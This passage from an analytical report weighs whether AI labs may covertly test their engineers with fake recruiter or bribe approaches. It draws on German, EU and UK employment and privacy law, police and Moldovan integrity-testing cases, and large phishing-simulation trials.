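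A lab that wants to rely on a test in court has to be able to prove exactly what its tester did, so the tester should save every message she sends or receives.

The ruling is less helpful on whether the lab may run the test at all. The saleswoman was at work and handling her employer's money, and recording a surplus was part of her job. A tester posing as a headhunter might write to an engineer at home, on a private account, about a new job, which the engineer is entitled to want. The test records would then show the lab who is thinking of leaving, which has nothing to do with espionage. A lab could avoid this by dropping the job offer and having the tester pose as a researcher with a question.

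Other cases suggest that the more intrusive a covert measure is, the stronger the employer's grounds must be. In *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht accepted that an employer may have a detective secretly watch an employee when facts support a concrete suspicion of a serious breach. Under the court's *Verdachtskündigung* ruling (2003), an employer can use secret footage only if there was a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct against the employer. But in *Ordentliche Verdachtskündigung* (2019), the court held that an employer doesn't always need suspicion before looking at non-private files on a work computer.

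The headhunter test is more intrusive than reading a work file but less intrusive than hiring a detective to follow someone. It helps the lab's case that the test is brief and that the engineer can end it by not replying, but the test deceives her when nobody suspects her of anything. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Surveillance of employees* lists honesty checks among the uses of private detectives and says that employers may use detectives only under narrow conditions. An employer who breaches those conditions may be unable to use the evidence in court, or may have to pay a fine or damages to the employee.

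German courts also protect private conversations from secret listeners. In the case behind a 1982 ruling, *2 AZR 1237/79*, an employer let someone listen over an office intercom while he spoke behind closed doors to an employee he wanted to dismiss. The court wouldn't let the listener testify. The Bundesarbeitsgericht later applied similar reasoning to a person who secretly listened to a phone call. A lab's manager therefore shouldn't listen silently while the tester phones an engineer. Neither ruling stops the tester from testifying about the call, because she took part in it.

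### When the works council must agree

Where staff have elected a works council, section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives it a right of co-determination over matters including rules on order and conduct in the workplace and technical equipment for monitoring how staff behave or perform. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

The cashier ruling depended on the test using no technical aids, which a lab would find hard to imitate. The court reads the rule on technical equipment broadly, and in 2018 it applied it to software as ordinary as a spreadsheet of staff attendance. A platform that sends the headhunter's messages and logs the replies would almost certainly count as technical equipment. A tester who chats to a researcher at a conference and describes the conversation to one manager might avoid the rule, but would give the lab only anecdotal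 evidence.

The duty to report approaches may also need the works council's consent. In 2008 the court gave works councils a say over parts of an American company's ethics code, including a standard procedure staff had to use to report breaches. A German works council could probably claim the same say over a compulsory procedure for reporting recruiters. Since the test measures whether staff follow that procedure, it makes sense for the lab to negotiate the test and the procedure together.

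Employers have also looked for ways around the works council. In a Munich appeal case, Arbeitsgerichtsbarkeit Bayern's *11 Sa 872/13*, the landlord of a motorway service area had paid another company to send test customers to its tenant's coffee bar. When two of them ordered the same item one after the other, the seller entered one sale and put both payments into the open till. One argument in the case was that the works council had no rights because another company had sent the testers. Even if that argument is sound, it wouldn't help a lab that hires the testers itself.

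The lab can negotiate with the works council and still surprise the staff it tests. They could agree that the lab may send staff fake approaches during the next year, that it will delete names within a week, and that no one will lose their job over the results. The council members would know roughly what was coming, so the lab should leave them out of the sample.

### Privacy rules across Europe

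The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies as soon as the lab records how a named engineer answered. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. The lab would more likely rely on its legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and would have to show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the engineer's. It would struggle to show that it needs names if it could use totals to check whether the reporting system works.

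Article 13 is a more awkward obstacle for a covert test. Anyone who collects personal data directly from a person must tell her, when collecting it, who they are and what the data is for. The headhunter has to lie about both. But the duty doesn't apply to information the person already has, so a lab could tell staff in its privacy notice that it tests them with invented approaches, which company does the testing, and how long it keeps the results. It wouldn't have to say when a test will take place.

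Schnebbe (2020), in *Kündigung*, notes that Article 13 requires considerably more than the earlier German rules and concludes that monitoring an employee is lawful, if at all, only on concrete suspicion and after a full weighing of interests. He expected the Federal Labour Court to keep to its existing case law on investigations but pointed out that this case law would also have to hold up before the EU's Court of Justice. If he is right about suspicion, a German lab can't covertly test named employees at random, regardless of what the cashier ruling allowed.

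The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, has considered covert monitoring more directly. In Bărbulescu v Romania (2017), it ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. It told national courts to ask, among other things, whether the employer had warned the employee in advance, how intrusive the monitoring was, whether the employer had good reasons for it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

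Two years later, in López Ribalda v Spain, the court ruled against supermarket cashiers whose employer had filmed them with hidden cameras for ten days after losing stock. According to JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, the recordings showed them letting customers and colleagues leave with unpaid goods and cancelling sales after scanning them. The judges accepted the lack of warning because the employer reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had suffered substantial losses. They added that a slight suspicion would not be enough.

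Both rulings concern what states must do to protect privacy, so national courts apply them to employers indirectly. A lab with no suspect has no evidence comparable to the supermarket's missing stock to justify a covert test. It can answer the Bărbulescu questions better if it warns staff in advance, keeps the test short and contacts them only through work accounts.

### Britain

Britain kept most of the EU's privacy rules after it left, and the Strasbourg rulings still apply there. In October 2023 guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, said employers should monitor staff covertly only in exceptional circumstances, such as when telling them would make it harder to prevent or detect suspected crime or gross misconduct. Senior management should approve the monitoring, and the employer should assess its effect on privacy beforehand and keep it short and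 narrow.

The guidance is mainly about watching and recording people at work, and a fake headhunter does neither. A lab might argue that it is running a security exercise, much like a phishing drill. That argument is plausible when the firm reports totals, but much less so when it gives the lab a file on how particular engineers behaved, because the lab is then learning about individuals by deceiving them, which is the regulator's concern about covert monitoring.

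British employees can also complain to an employment tribunal. An engineer dismissed for what she told the headhunter could claim unfair dismissal, and the tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer might have acted as the lab did. Every employment contract contains an implied duty not to destroy trust between employer and employee without good reason. An employee who resigned over a particularly nasty test could argue that the lab had broken this duty.

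Tribunals don't automatically reject covert evidence. In 2013 an appeal tribunal overturned a finding that Swansea council had unfairly dismissed a worker. The council had secretly filmed him outside a sports centre, where he was playing squash when he should have been working. But a colleague had already seen him there, so the council had grounds for suspicion before it started filming.

### What a lab may do in each place

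The table gives the likely position for the headhunter test and some variations on it. "Conditions" means the lab can go ahead if it meets them.

| Test | California | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know the programme exists and the lab receives totals | Allowed on conditions: a licensed firm, or the lab's own staff | Allowed on conditions: a privacy notice, and usually the works council's agreement | Allowed on conditions: a privacy notice and an assessment of the effect on privacy |
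| Nobody warns staff and the lab receives the names of people it does not suspect | Probably barred if an outside firm does it; the lab's own team has more freedom | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| A secret test of one employee whom the lab has good reason to suspect | Allowed on conditions: a licensed firm, and a copy or summary if the lab punishes her | Allowed on conditions: facts pointing to a serious breach, and no milder way to find out | Allowed on conditions: suspected crime or gross misconduct, and senior approval |
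| Secretly recording the tester's phone call | Barred without everyone's consent | Barred without everyone's consent | Rarely justified |

Lawyers would disagree about several of these entries, partly because no court in any of the three places appears to have ruled on an employer that posed as a recruiter to its own staff. California judges have yet to decide whether an invented conversation can produce an investigative consumer report. A firm's lawyers could reasonably advise it to assume that it can, because completing the forms costs less than facing a claim.

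The German cashier ruling is older than the GDPR, and the EU's Court of Justice has not said whether an employer may still run such tests without suspicion. Peters and Mengel, who write on German employment law, add that the highest courts have not fully settled whether an employer can use evidence obtained by ignoring the works council. The Federal Labour Court has allowed such evidence at least once, in a case involving a secret video, but the employer had good grounds for filming, and the works council later agreed to the use of the recording and to the dismissal.

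## Whether police and financial integrity stings are a precedent

No reported case concerns an AI lab, so a lab's lawyers have to argue from cases about cashiers. Police forces have much more experience of covert tests, having staged temptations for their own officers since the 1970s. Judges have also ruled on similar tests of other officials, including some who were not suspected of anything. An advocate of testing lab staff can fairly cite these tests as proof that a democracy may lawfully run them, but how much they prove depends on who ran them, under what law, and what happened to the people who failed.

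### How a police integrity test runs

Police integrity testing goes back to the Knapp Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York Police Department from 1970 to 1972. According to *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a brief from DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on police governance, the commission suggested that undercover officers test colleagues already suspected of corruption by staging opportunities for it. Forces in Australia, Hungary and Romania have also used such tests.

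Suppose a woman hands a patrol officer a wallet and says she found it on a bench. She works for internal affairs, the unit that investigates the force's own staff, and the wallet holds $200 in notes whose serial numbers the unit has recorded. A hidden camera films the handover. At the end of the shift, investigators check the officer's entry in the property record. If he entered $200, he has passed and may never learn that it was a test. If he entered $120, they have evidence of theft, and the film shows that the woman did nothing to encourage him.

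Investigators can choose people to test at random or target them on the basis of intelligence. According to a committee of the Parliament of Australia, a force can run random tests across the whole organisation or only in higher-risk units. Investigators use targeted tests to "catch" or "clear" the people they have selected. Random tests are also meant to influence people who never take one. According to the South African research centre CSVR (2003), New York's Internal Affairs Bureau wanted officers to think that any member of the public, even a criminal suspect, might be a tester.

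Targeted tests have higher failure rates because investigators choose people they already have reason to suspect. Suppose 2 percent of officers would steal from the wallet, and the test catches every thief and never fails an honest officer. Investigators who test 500 officers at random should expect about 10 failures. Now suppose they test only officers who have attracted complaints, and a thief is 20 times as likely as an honest officer to attract one. The odds that a tested officer is a thief rise from 2:98 to 40:98, so about 29 percent will fail, although still only 2 percent of the force would steal. A high failure rate from a targeted programme is therefore almost useless for estimating how many lab employees would take a bribe.

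New York's police added random integrity tests in the 1990s partly to obtain their first statistical measure of corruption. But a low failure rate is hard to interpret, because officers who know about the tests may recognise one or behave well only while they think someone is watching. A police commander might be content with either explanation, since the tests would still be deterring theft. The same result would be much less useful to a lab that wanted to know how its engineers would respond to a foreign recruiter.

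An outside body also monitored the New York police. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani created the New York City Commission to Combat Police Corruption by executive order in February 1995. Its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) covered four studies of internal affairs, including the commission's review of the force's integrity tests.

Australian forces were more hesitant about random tests. Prenzler and Ronken (2001), in *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*, found that some agencies had seriously considered them, but that legal, ethical and practical concerns had stopped all of them from introducing any, except for drugs and alcohol. Prenzler and Ronken still saw possible benefits in using random tests to audit behaviour. In February 2010 an Australian parliamentary committee supported integrity tests for the federal police in principle, but thought at that stage that the tests should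 be based on intelligence and monitored by an outside agency. It also worried about entrapment and cost.

Investigative agencies in Western Australia and New South Wales had no separate units for integrity tests and treated them as one method among others, according to evidence given to the Parliament of Australia. Senior officers seem to have agreed with this approach. In a study of 114 police managers, most of them Australian, support was strong for targeted tests where someone suspected serious corruption, but only moderate for random tests. Australian practice is therefore a better precedent for testing an engineer whom a lab already suspects than for sending fake recruiters to 200 engineers.

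### What counts as entrapment

Entrapment rules mainly restrain the police, but judges also draw on them in employment disputes. The leading cases show how a test that begins innocently can become unfair.

In Jacobson v. United States (1992), a Nebraska farmer had bought two magazines of nude photographs of boys while that was still legal. Government agents then wrote to him for more than two years in the names of invented organisations and a pen pal, until he ordered illegal material. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the agents first approached him. An engineer who accepted money after months of friendly messages from a tester could make a similar complaint. Real recruiters also take months, so the more realistic the test, the harder it is to tell whether the engineer was disposed to take money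 before the tester made contact.

English judges look more closely at what the police did. In Looseley (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that entrapment is not a defence but that a court should stop a prosecution if the police did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime. In a second case decided with it, undercover officers had sold a man cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him to get them heroin, which he did not normally deal in. The Lords agreed that the trial judge had been entitled to stop that prosecution. Officers do not always need to suspect a particular person. It can be enough to have good reason to suspect that crimes are happening in a particular place.

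In cases of alleged police incitement, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the officers were essentially passive. In Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal (1998), two plain-clothes officers asked a man with no criminal record to supply heroin, and the court found his trial unfair. Ramanauskas v. Lithuania (2008) is closer to a staged recruitment. An anti-corruption officer repeatedly offered money to a prosecutor, who at first refused and then gave in, and the court again found the trial unfair. If a defendant makes a plausible claim of incitement, prosecutors have to disprove it. A tester who keeps raising her offer until an engineer accepts would fail the court's test, whatever his answer seemed to reveal about his loyalty.

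### Random bribery tests in Moldova

Moldova has come closest to a court test of offering bribes to staff whom nobody suspects. In December 2013 its parliament passed Law No. 325, which let the National Anticorruption Center test public officials, including judges. The testers used false identities and had to record the tests. An official found to have tolerated corruption had to be dismissed.

Four Communist members of parliament challenged the law as it applied to judges, and the Constitutional Court asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, for an opinion. According to the Legal Resources Centre from Moldova's *Newsletter no. 4* (2014), the commission objected that testers could approach a judge without objective suspicion, that the judge could not see the confidential evidence against him, and that oversight amounted to little more than an annual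 statistical report to parliament. It added that a tester who offered a judge money under a false name was an agent provocateur. According to IPN's *Venice Commission offers opinion on integrity testing*, the commission was also concerned that covert recording could intrude on a judge's private life.

Four days after that opinion, a Council of Europe adviser published a view much more favorable to integrity tests. *Integrity Testing* (Hoppe, 2014), which the Anticorruption Center had requested, argued that a disciplinary test differs from a criminal sting because nobody who fails it faces detention, a fine or a house search. The worst outcome is that the person can no longer hold public office. Hoppe also thought that tests protected the independence of judges, since bribery threatens it.

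The Constitutional Court mostly followed the Venice Commission. On 16 April 2015 it struck down parts of the law, holding that officials who could lose their jobs over a test deserved the safeguards of a criminal trial. According to the Legal Resources Centre from Moldova's *Newsletter no. 6* (2015), the court's main objections were that the Center could start a test without prior grounds, that testers had unlimited discretion, and that officials could defend themselves only after they had been punished. Investigators also made secret recordings without a judge's permission. The court thought that a body under the government's control was not independent enough to test judges. The ruling left most of the law in place but made the tests impossible to run.

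In IPN's *CC deprived Anticorruption Center of important instrument for preventing corruption, Cristina Tarna*, the Center's deputy director said that the ruling had taken away an instrument that was starting to work. In some institutions, she said, every employee in a responsible post had failed the test. Officials had also begun to report attempts to bribe them, including seven cases reported by judges. These figures are weak evidence because Tarna was defending her own institution and gave no totals, and some of the bribes that judges reported may have come from the Center's own testers. Where everyone failed, the institution may have been corrupt or the temptation may have been too strong.

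The increase in reporting is the most relevant part for a lab. A 2004 United Nations handbook recommends integrity tests partly because officials will mistake real bribe offers for tests and report them to protect their jobs. A lab that announced its own testing programme could hope for the same effect.

### The inspector and the chainsaw

Moldova rewrote the law after 2015. Investigators must now identify a risk of corruption in a particular institution before they test its staff, and a judge has to authorise the tests. Employers must tell officials that they may be tested, and officials must sign to confirm that they were told. Officials who fail can face only disciplinary sanctions, because prosecutors may not use the evidence in a criminal trial. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Justice reinstated one official because nobody had warned him that such tests existed.

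In May 2019, Ivan Cavca, who ran a local branch of the environmental inspectorate, was tested under the revised law. He had never been disciplined, but investigators had confirmed cases of corruption at the inspectorate, and a judge had approved random tests there. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), a caller reported illegal tree-felling, and Cavca found a man who had cut down a tree. The man, an undercover tester, offered him various items to settle the matter quietly. Cavca refused and fined him.

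A police test with a wallet would have ended there, and Cavca would have passed. But the tester came back to show that he had paid the fine, and Cavca told him that the chainsaw had to be confiscated too. The tester said he had another one. Outside, he asked whether Cavca needed the saw. Cavca said yes and pointed out a car where the tester could leave it. Cavca later said that the tester had offered him brandy, fish and money before the saw, and had pressed him until he gave in. The government replied that Cavca had refused at first only because a forester was there and somebody had made a formal complaint.

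A judge watched the recordings and, without hearing from Cavca, decided in January 2020 that he had failed. He lost his job that May and could not work as a public official for five years. Cavca told the Moldovan courts that he had been entrapped and that nobody had warned him about the tests, but the courts never properly answered either point.

The Strasbourg judges found unanimously that his hearing had been unfair, but they did not decide whether the tester had entrapped him. They held that an integrity test is not in itself entrapment, and that the authorities may test a group at random without suspecting any individual in it, provided they clearly identify and prove a risk of corruption within the group. Strong safeguards must apply at every stage, including a right to challenge the result in court.

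This is a more permissive position than Moldova's judges took in 2015. They had applied the safeguards of a criminal trial because dismissal was so serious, while Strasbourg treated dismissal as a disciplinary matter, much as Hoppe had done, and adapted the entrapment rules to fit. An advocate of random testing can therefore cite Cavca. But the judges had evidence of corruption at the inspectorate, and a lab would have to show a comparable risk among its own staff. Expert opinion that recruiters find AI labs attractive is much weaker evidence than confirmed cases of employees selling secrets.

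Moldova has not abandoned the tests. In December 2021 its Constitutional Court struck down the rule that barred officials from hearings on their own results. Testing staff is now an optional stage under the law, and in March 2026 the National Anticorruption Center (2026) was still reporting to parliament on its work under that law.

### Mystery shoppers and an invented arms deal

Financial regulators deceive firms' staff more often and with much less controversy. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, sent people posing as customers to ask six retail banking firms for investment advice. It found that advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11 percent of the 231 visits and, in another 15 percent, did not collect enough information to be sure their advice was suitable.

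Mystery shopping is a good model for the milder tests of lab staff. The shopper acts like an ordinary customer, the adviser only has to do her job, and the regulator mainly wants to know how well the firm trains and supervises its staff. A lab does something similar when it asks a testing firm what share of staff reported a strange message, without asking for names. Mystery shopping is a poor model for staged bribes, because bad advice may only reflect poor training and doesn't show whether an adviser would steal from a customer.

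An FBI operation against the arms trade is a closer match to a staged bribe. Undercover agents pretended to represent the defence minister of Gabon and offered salespeople a share in a $15 million contract to equip the presidential guard if they paid a 20 percent commission, part of which would go to the minister. American law forbids companies to bribe foreign officials. In January 2010 the Justice Department announced charges against 22 people. Agents had arrested most of them at a trade show in Las Vegas.

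Two long trials in 2011 and early 2012 produced no jury convictions. In February 2012 the department dropped the remaining charges, and it later dropped the cases against the defendants who had pleaded guilty. The defence had attacked the informant who introduced the salespeople to the agents, and who had himself confessed to bribery. It had also argued that a "commission" need not mean a bribe.

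That last argument would be a problem for a lab that tested its staff with offers of paid consulting, because an engineer who took the fee could plausibly say she thought it was legitimate. If the tester says outright that the fee is for a secret, an engineer who accepts gives clearer evidence of disloyalty, but the test no longer resembles the way recruiters work. The FBI could not persuade a jury even with months of recordings and a team of prosecutors.

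### What carries over to an AI lab

Police officers and inspectors hold public office. They can arrest or fine people, and a citizen who meets a corrupt one cannot choose a different one. This helps to explain why Moldova's Constitutional Court objected to the method of testing rather than the aim. Its president, Alexandru Tanase, said that the state may test all its officials without exception, IPN reported. An engineer at a private company does not hold public office. The damage a stolen model could do is a reason for a legislature to consider a law, but it does not give a lab the powers that law would create.

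Moldova's tests also rest on a statute, and the lab has no equivalent. The Venice Commission thought that a tester who offers a judge money commits an offence even under such a statute. A private tester in London has no exemption under Britain's Bribery Act and would be in a weaker position than a Moldovan official.

The lab could imitate the oversight more easily. It could ask a retired judge to approve each test in advance, limit how many times a tester may repeat an offer, and review the recordings afterwards. But the lab would be paying the judge, who would have no power to compel it. New York's police monitors answered to the mayor, not the police commissioner. For comparable independence, the lab might let its staff help choose the judge, or it might publish the judge's findings.

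Advance notice is the simplest safeguard to copy. If Moldova can warn its officials in writing and still run useful tests, a lab can put the same warning in its employment contracts. The lab would also have to get signatures from staff who joined before the programme began. The official who got his job back in 2016 had not signed the warning.

The consequences of failing are harder to compare. Under the Moldovan rules, the record of a failed test lasts five years for someone who broke the anti-corruption rules and one year for someone who only failed to report an approach. A lab could sensibly make the same distinction. But Moldova bars people only from public employment, while only a few companies build frontier AI. If their security chiefs quietly told each other who had failed, an engineer who failed one lab's test might never work in her field again, and she would have no register to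 inspect and nobody to appeal to.

None of these programmes tested how people respond to threats. The Moldovan tester offered Cavca gifts, and the FBI's agents offered a profitable contract. Police testers avoid threats because courts treat pressure as a sign of incitement, and the UN handbook recommends recording tests partly to prove that the testers did not coerce anyone. A staged threat would break the rules that make these tests defensible. Fifty years of police testing, however successful, therefore gives a lab no evidence of how an engineer would respond to a threat, such as a stranger sending her a photograph of her father's house.

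## Whether deceptive phishing tests measure or improve resistance

Many employers already deceive their staff mildly, often every month, by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link usually lands on a web page that explains the test and how to spot phishing emails, a method security firms call embedded training. Researchers have studied these simulations in large workplaces for years, and their results are the best available guide to what a lab could learn by sending its engineers fake recruiters, and to whether the engineers would learn anything.

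### Three large trials of training

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees between July 2019 and October 2020. Half of them saw a training page whenever they failed a test, and the other half did not. The trained half went on to click more, 3,593 times against 3,087.

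The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is only a possible explanation.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The employees received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups got different kinds of training after a click, while a fifth got an error page that did not mention phishing. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in a trial this large,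 but it is small.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared three groups of staff at an American financial-technology firm. One group had watched training videos, another had also done interactive exercises, and the third had not yet been trained. Everyone then received one fake email, and 10.5 percent of the trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained staff.

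| Study | Staff | Fake emails | Who clicked | Effect of training on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | Eight each over 15 months | 32% at least once | 16% more clicks |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | One a month for eight months | 56% at least once | 1.7 points lower |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | One each | 10.4% | 0.7 points higher, which could be chance |

The title of Rozema and Davis's paper is stronger than their data justify. Regulations required the firm to train most of its staff, so the untrained group had only 462 people. The difference between the groups therefore has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way. Their result is compatible with training that cuts clicks by two points, and so with the small benefit found in San Diego.

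Studies with small groups can also make training look more effective than it is. In a poster on roughly 4,000 employees, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote that interactive training had increased reporting of phishing emails by 37 percent. In their larger study, 9.9 percent of people who received interactive training reported the email, compared with 8.9 percent of those who received no training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

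### The studies that found a benefit

Ho and colleagues found that most earlier research favoured training. Much of that work took place in laboratories, where volunteers might spend 15 minutes on the material. At the hospital system, over half of all training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent. People who had finished an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests. They may have been more careful to begin with, but staff who finished the non-interactive pages showed no such improvement, so the exercise itself may have helped.

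Some workplace studies also reported falling click rates, but without an untrained group the researchers could not tell whether staff had learned something or the later emails were easier to spot. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain's team, included a comparison and reported that rewards did not help and that training delivered later worked as well as training delivered at the moment of the click. According to Ho and colleagues, that study found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing another test worked just as well, so most of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

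*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports the newest favourable result, from a university pilot of a personalised training tool. People who used the tool scored an average of 93 on a quiz, compared with 85 for users of a commercial product and 82 for people with no training. Quiz takers know that some of the emails are fake, so their scores are a poor guide to how they would respond to a real phishing email on a busy morning.

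### Why the click rate depends on the email

In San Diego, a fake message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. The same workforce could look careful or careless depending on which email the security team picked. A message about enrolling for benefits, a subject similar to vacation policy, fooled only 7.6 percent.

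The Phish Scale, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a method for rating this difficulty. Raters look for clues in the email, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious link, and judge how closely its story matches what the recipients normally deal with at work. An email with few clues and a close match counts as hard. At the financial-technology firm, 7.0 percent of staff clicked on easy emails, 8.7 percent on medium ones and 15.0 percent on hard ones. Training also seemed to help relatively more against the hard emails, but if the firm spread the emails evenly, fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard one.

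Rozema and Davis point out that a manager who has promised a click rate of 2 percent can reach it by sending phishing emails that are easier to spot. A fall in a lab's click rate from 12 percent to 3 percent would therefore be very weak evidence of improvement unless the two emails were equally hard to spot or an untrained group had also received the second one. The problem would be worse for tests that use fake recruiters. Nobody has a tested scale for rating how hard these approaches are to resist, and an engineer might ignore a generic job offer but reply at once to a stranger who had read her last paper.

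Rating an email's clues is also difficult. NIST researchers tested 26 kinds of clue on more than 50,000 Walmart employees (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, *Phish Out of Water*, 2026). Overall, 7.22 percent clicked and 16.81 percent reported the email. Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of clue made no difference to clicking.

### Whether some people are simply clickers

Whether someone clicks depends on the person as well as the email. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university ran on 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, such as technical skill or a high-pressure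 job. Clicking on one email and then seeing the page that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

Still, four out of five people who clicked on one email did not click on the next. A lab would be wrong to treat the people who click as its weak points and everyone else as safe. Someone with a steady 10 percent chance of clicking each month has a 57 percent chance of clicking at least once in eight months, which is about the share of people who did so in San Diego. Hundreds of people there avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth.

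At the university, the page people saw after clicking also affected whether they clicked again. Pages that explained how to report a suspicious email, or how attackers play on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the tendency to click again, while pages that marked up the clues in the email slightly increased it. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who closed it. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a failure with no consequences can embolden people.

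### Clicks or reports

Companies that sell simulations tend to defend the click rate. John Wilson of the security firm Fortra calls it the most important measure of training because a single click can let an attacker in. He is right about the risk, but it does little to support training. If 1,000 people receive an email and 10 percent click, the attacker gets 100 chances. Training as effective as San Diego's would still leave 83, and the attacker needs only one. The risk is a better argument for computer systems that stay secure after someone clicks.

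A writer for MM-ISAC, which shares security information among mining and metals companies, argues that having 1 percent of recipients report an email matters more than a low click rate. The trials give this some support. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, staff kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months, and 30 to 40 percent of their reports arrived within half an hour of the email. In the last five months, their reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns. Staff who were told they had caught a fake reported more afterward. At the university, 43 percent of those who reported one email also reported the next, compared with 4 percent of those who had not.

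Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security, cited by the security firm Sophos, objects that the San Diego trial counted only clicks. The objection is fair, because the trial would have missed any improvement in how staff reported phishing. The technology journalist Jim Love argues in *Coffee With Jim* that training works if employers find the right frequency and don't wear people out. He may be right, since none of the three large trials compared frequencies. But there was little sign of fatigue in San Diego, where staff completed 23 percent of their first training sessions and 24 percent of later ones.

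The biggest effect in any of these trials came from a warning the company put at the top of some of its fake emails. People who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while a group of about the same size that saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. The real effect may be smaller, because the company did not put the new warnings on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

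### Distress, notice and official advice

In several studies, staff who volunteered for interviews said they liked the exercises and found them useful, though volunteers may be the people who mind the exercises least. Ho and colleagues also list studies in which simulations caused stress, tired people with too many warnings or made them less confident in their abilities.

Even experienced organisers misjudge what a workforce will accept. Lain and colleagues planned a ninth email imitating CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as the boss, but the company cancelled it after it caused confusion. Rozema and Davis agreed with the firm's managers to leave out distressing stories, such as a family emergency. Criminals don't hold back in this way, so the tests probably miss some of the most effective emails. If a company won't send its staff a false email about a sick relative, it is hard to see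 how a lab could justify a false threat against a relative.

The US Department of Health and Human Services still recommends monthly simulated phishing and social engineering campaigns, as well as annual awareness training, for all medium and large healthcare organisations. In San Diego, however, staff who had recently done the annual training were no less likely to click than staff who had done it long before. NIST researchers treat the matter as open. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026) asked three experts why so many programmes fail to change behaviour and what organisations should measure instead.

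All three employers told staff in advance that fake emails might come, but not when. The hospital system also promised that the results would not affect anyone's job. Almost a third of the people who received the vacation email still clicked, so the notice didn't ruin the tests. A lab could therefore expect to catch people off guard even after announcing that it might send fake recruiters, although engineers may be more suspicious of a stranger than hospital staff are of an email about vacation.

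Staff also warn one another about phishing tests. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a trial that ran throughout 2024, spread participants over 30 random groups partly to stop colleagues in the same department from giving the test away. Such warnings distort the data, but a lab should want staff to warn one another about a real recruiter.

### From a click to a bribe

Clicking a phishing link takes only a moment's inattention, whereas someone who sells a secret has typically had weeks to think about it. A lab could therefore cut its click rate to nearly zero without learning any more about how many of its staff would take a bribe.

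Phishing is much closer to the start of a recruitment, when an engineer gets a friendly message from a stranger and has to decide what to do with it. If the ten employees approached by the foreign service in the earlier example reported the contact as often as staff reported fake emails at the university (5.6 percent), the financial-technology firm (9.6 percent) or Walmart (16.8 percent), the lab would have about a 44, 64 or 84 percent chance, respectively, of hearing about at least one approach.

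These figures could be too high or too low for recruitment attempts. Staff in the trials could report an email by clicking a button, but an engineer would have no such button if a recruiter wrote to her private account or met her at a conference. However, she may remember an odd question about her research longer than a fake parcel notice.

The trials also tested broad rather than tailored deception. Lain and colleagues deliberately avoided emails written for particular individuals, whereas a recruiter tailors the approach to one person, sometimes over months. A lab that sends 200 engineers the same message from an invented headhunter will learn only how they respond to a generic approach.

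Few labs have enough staff to check whether their own training on recruiters works. The San Diego team calculated that it needed 2,693 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in click rates. Several labs together might reach that number if they sent the same message and agreed to leave some staff untrained until the study ended.

A single lab can still copy what seemed to help at the university. As soon as a fake approach ends, the lab can tell the engineer exactly whom to contact next time instead of listing the clues she missed.

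## Whether research-ethics rules on deception can govern tests of employees

Research-ethics rules set out when scientists may deceive the people they study and how they must make amends afterwards. A lab that tells an engineer the truth as soon as a fake approach ends is doing what these rules require of psychologists. Few of the rules bind AI labs, but a lab could adopt them, and doing so would settle some arguments about which covert tests go too far.

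### What scientists must do before and after they deceive

Section 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if a study has significant value and no honest method would work. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must debrief participants by explaining the deception as early as they can, at the latest when they finish collecting data, and must let them withdraw their data. The association is revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, part of the programme for its August 2026 convention, still refers to a draft. A December 2024 version kept the rules on distress, debriefing and withdrawal.

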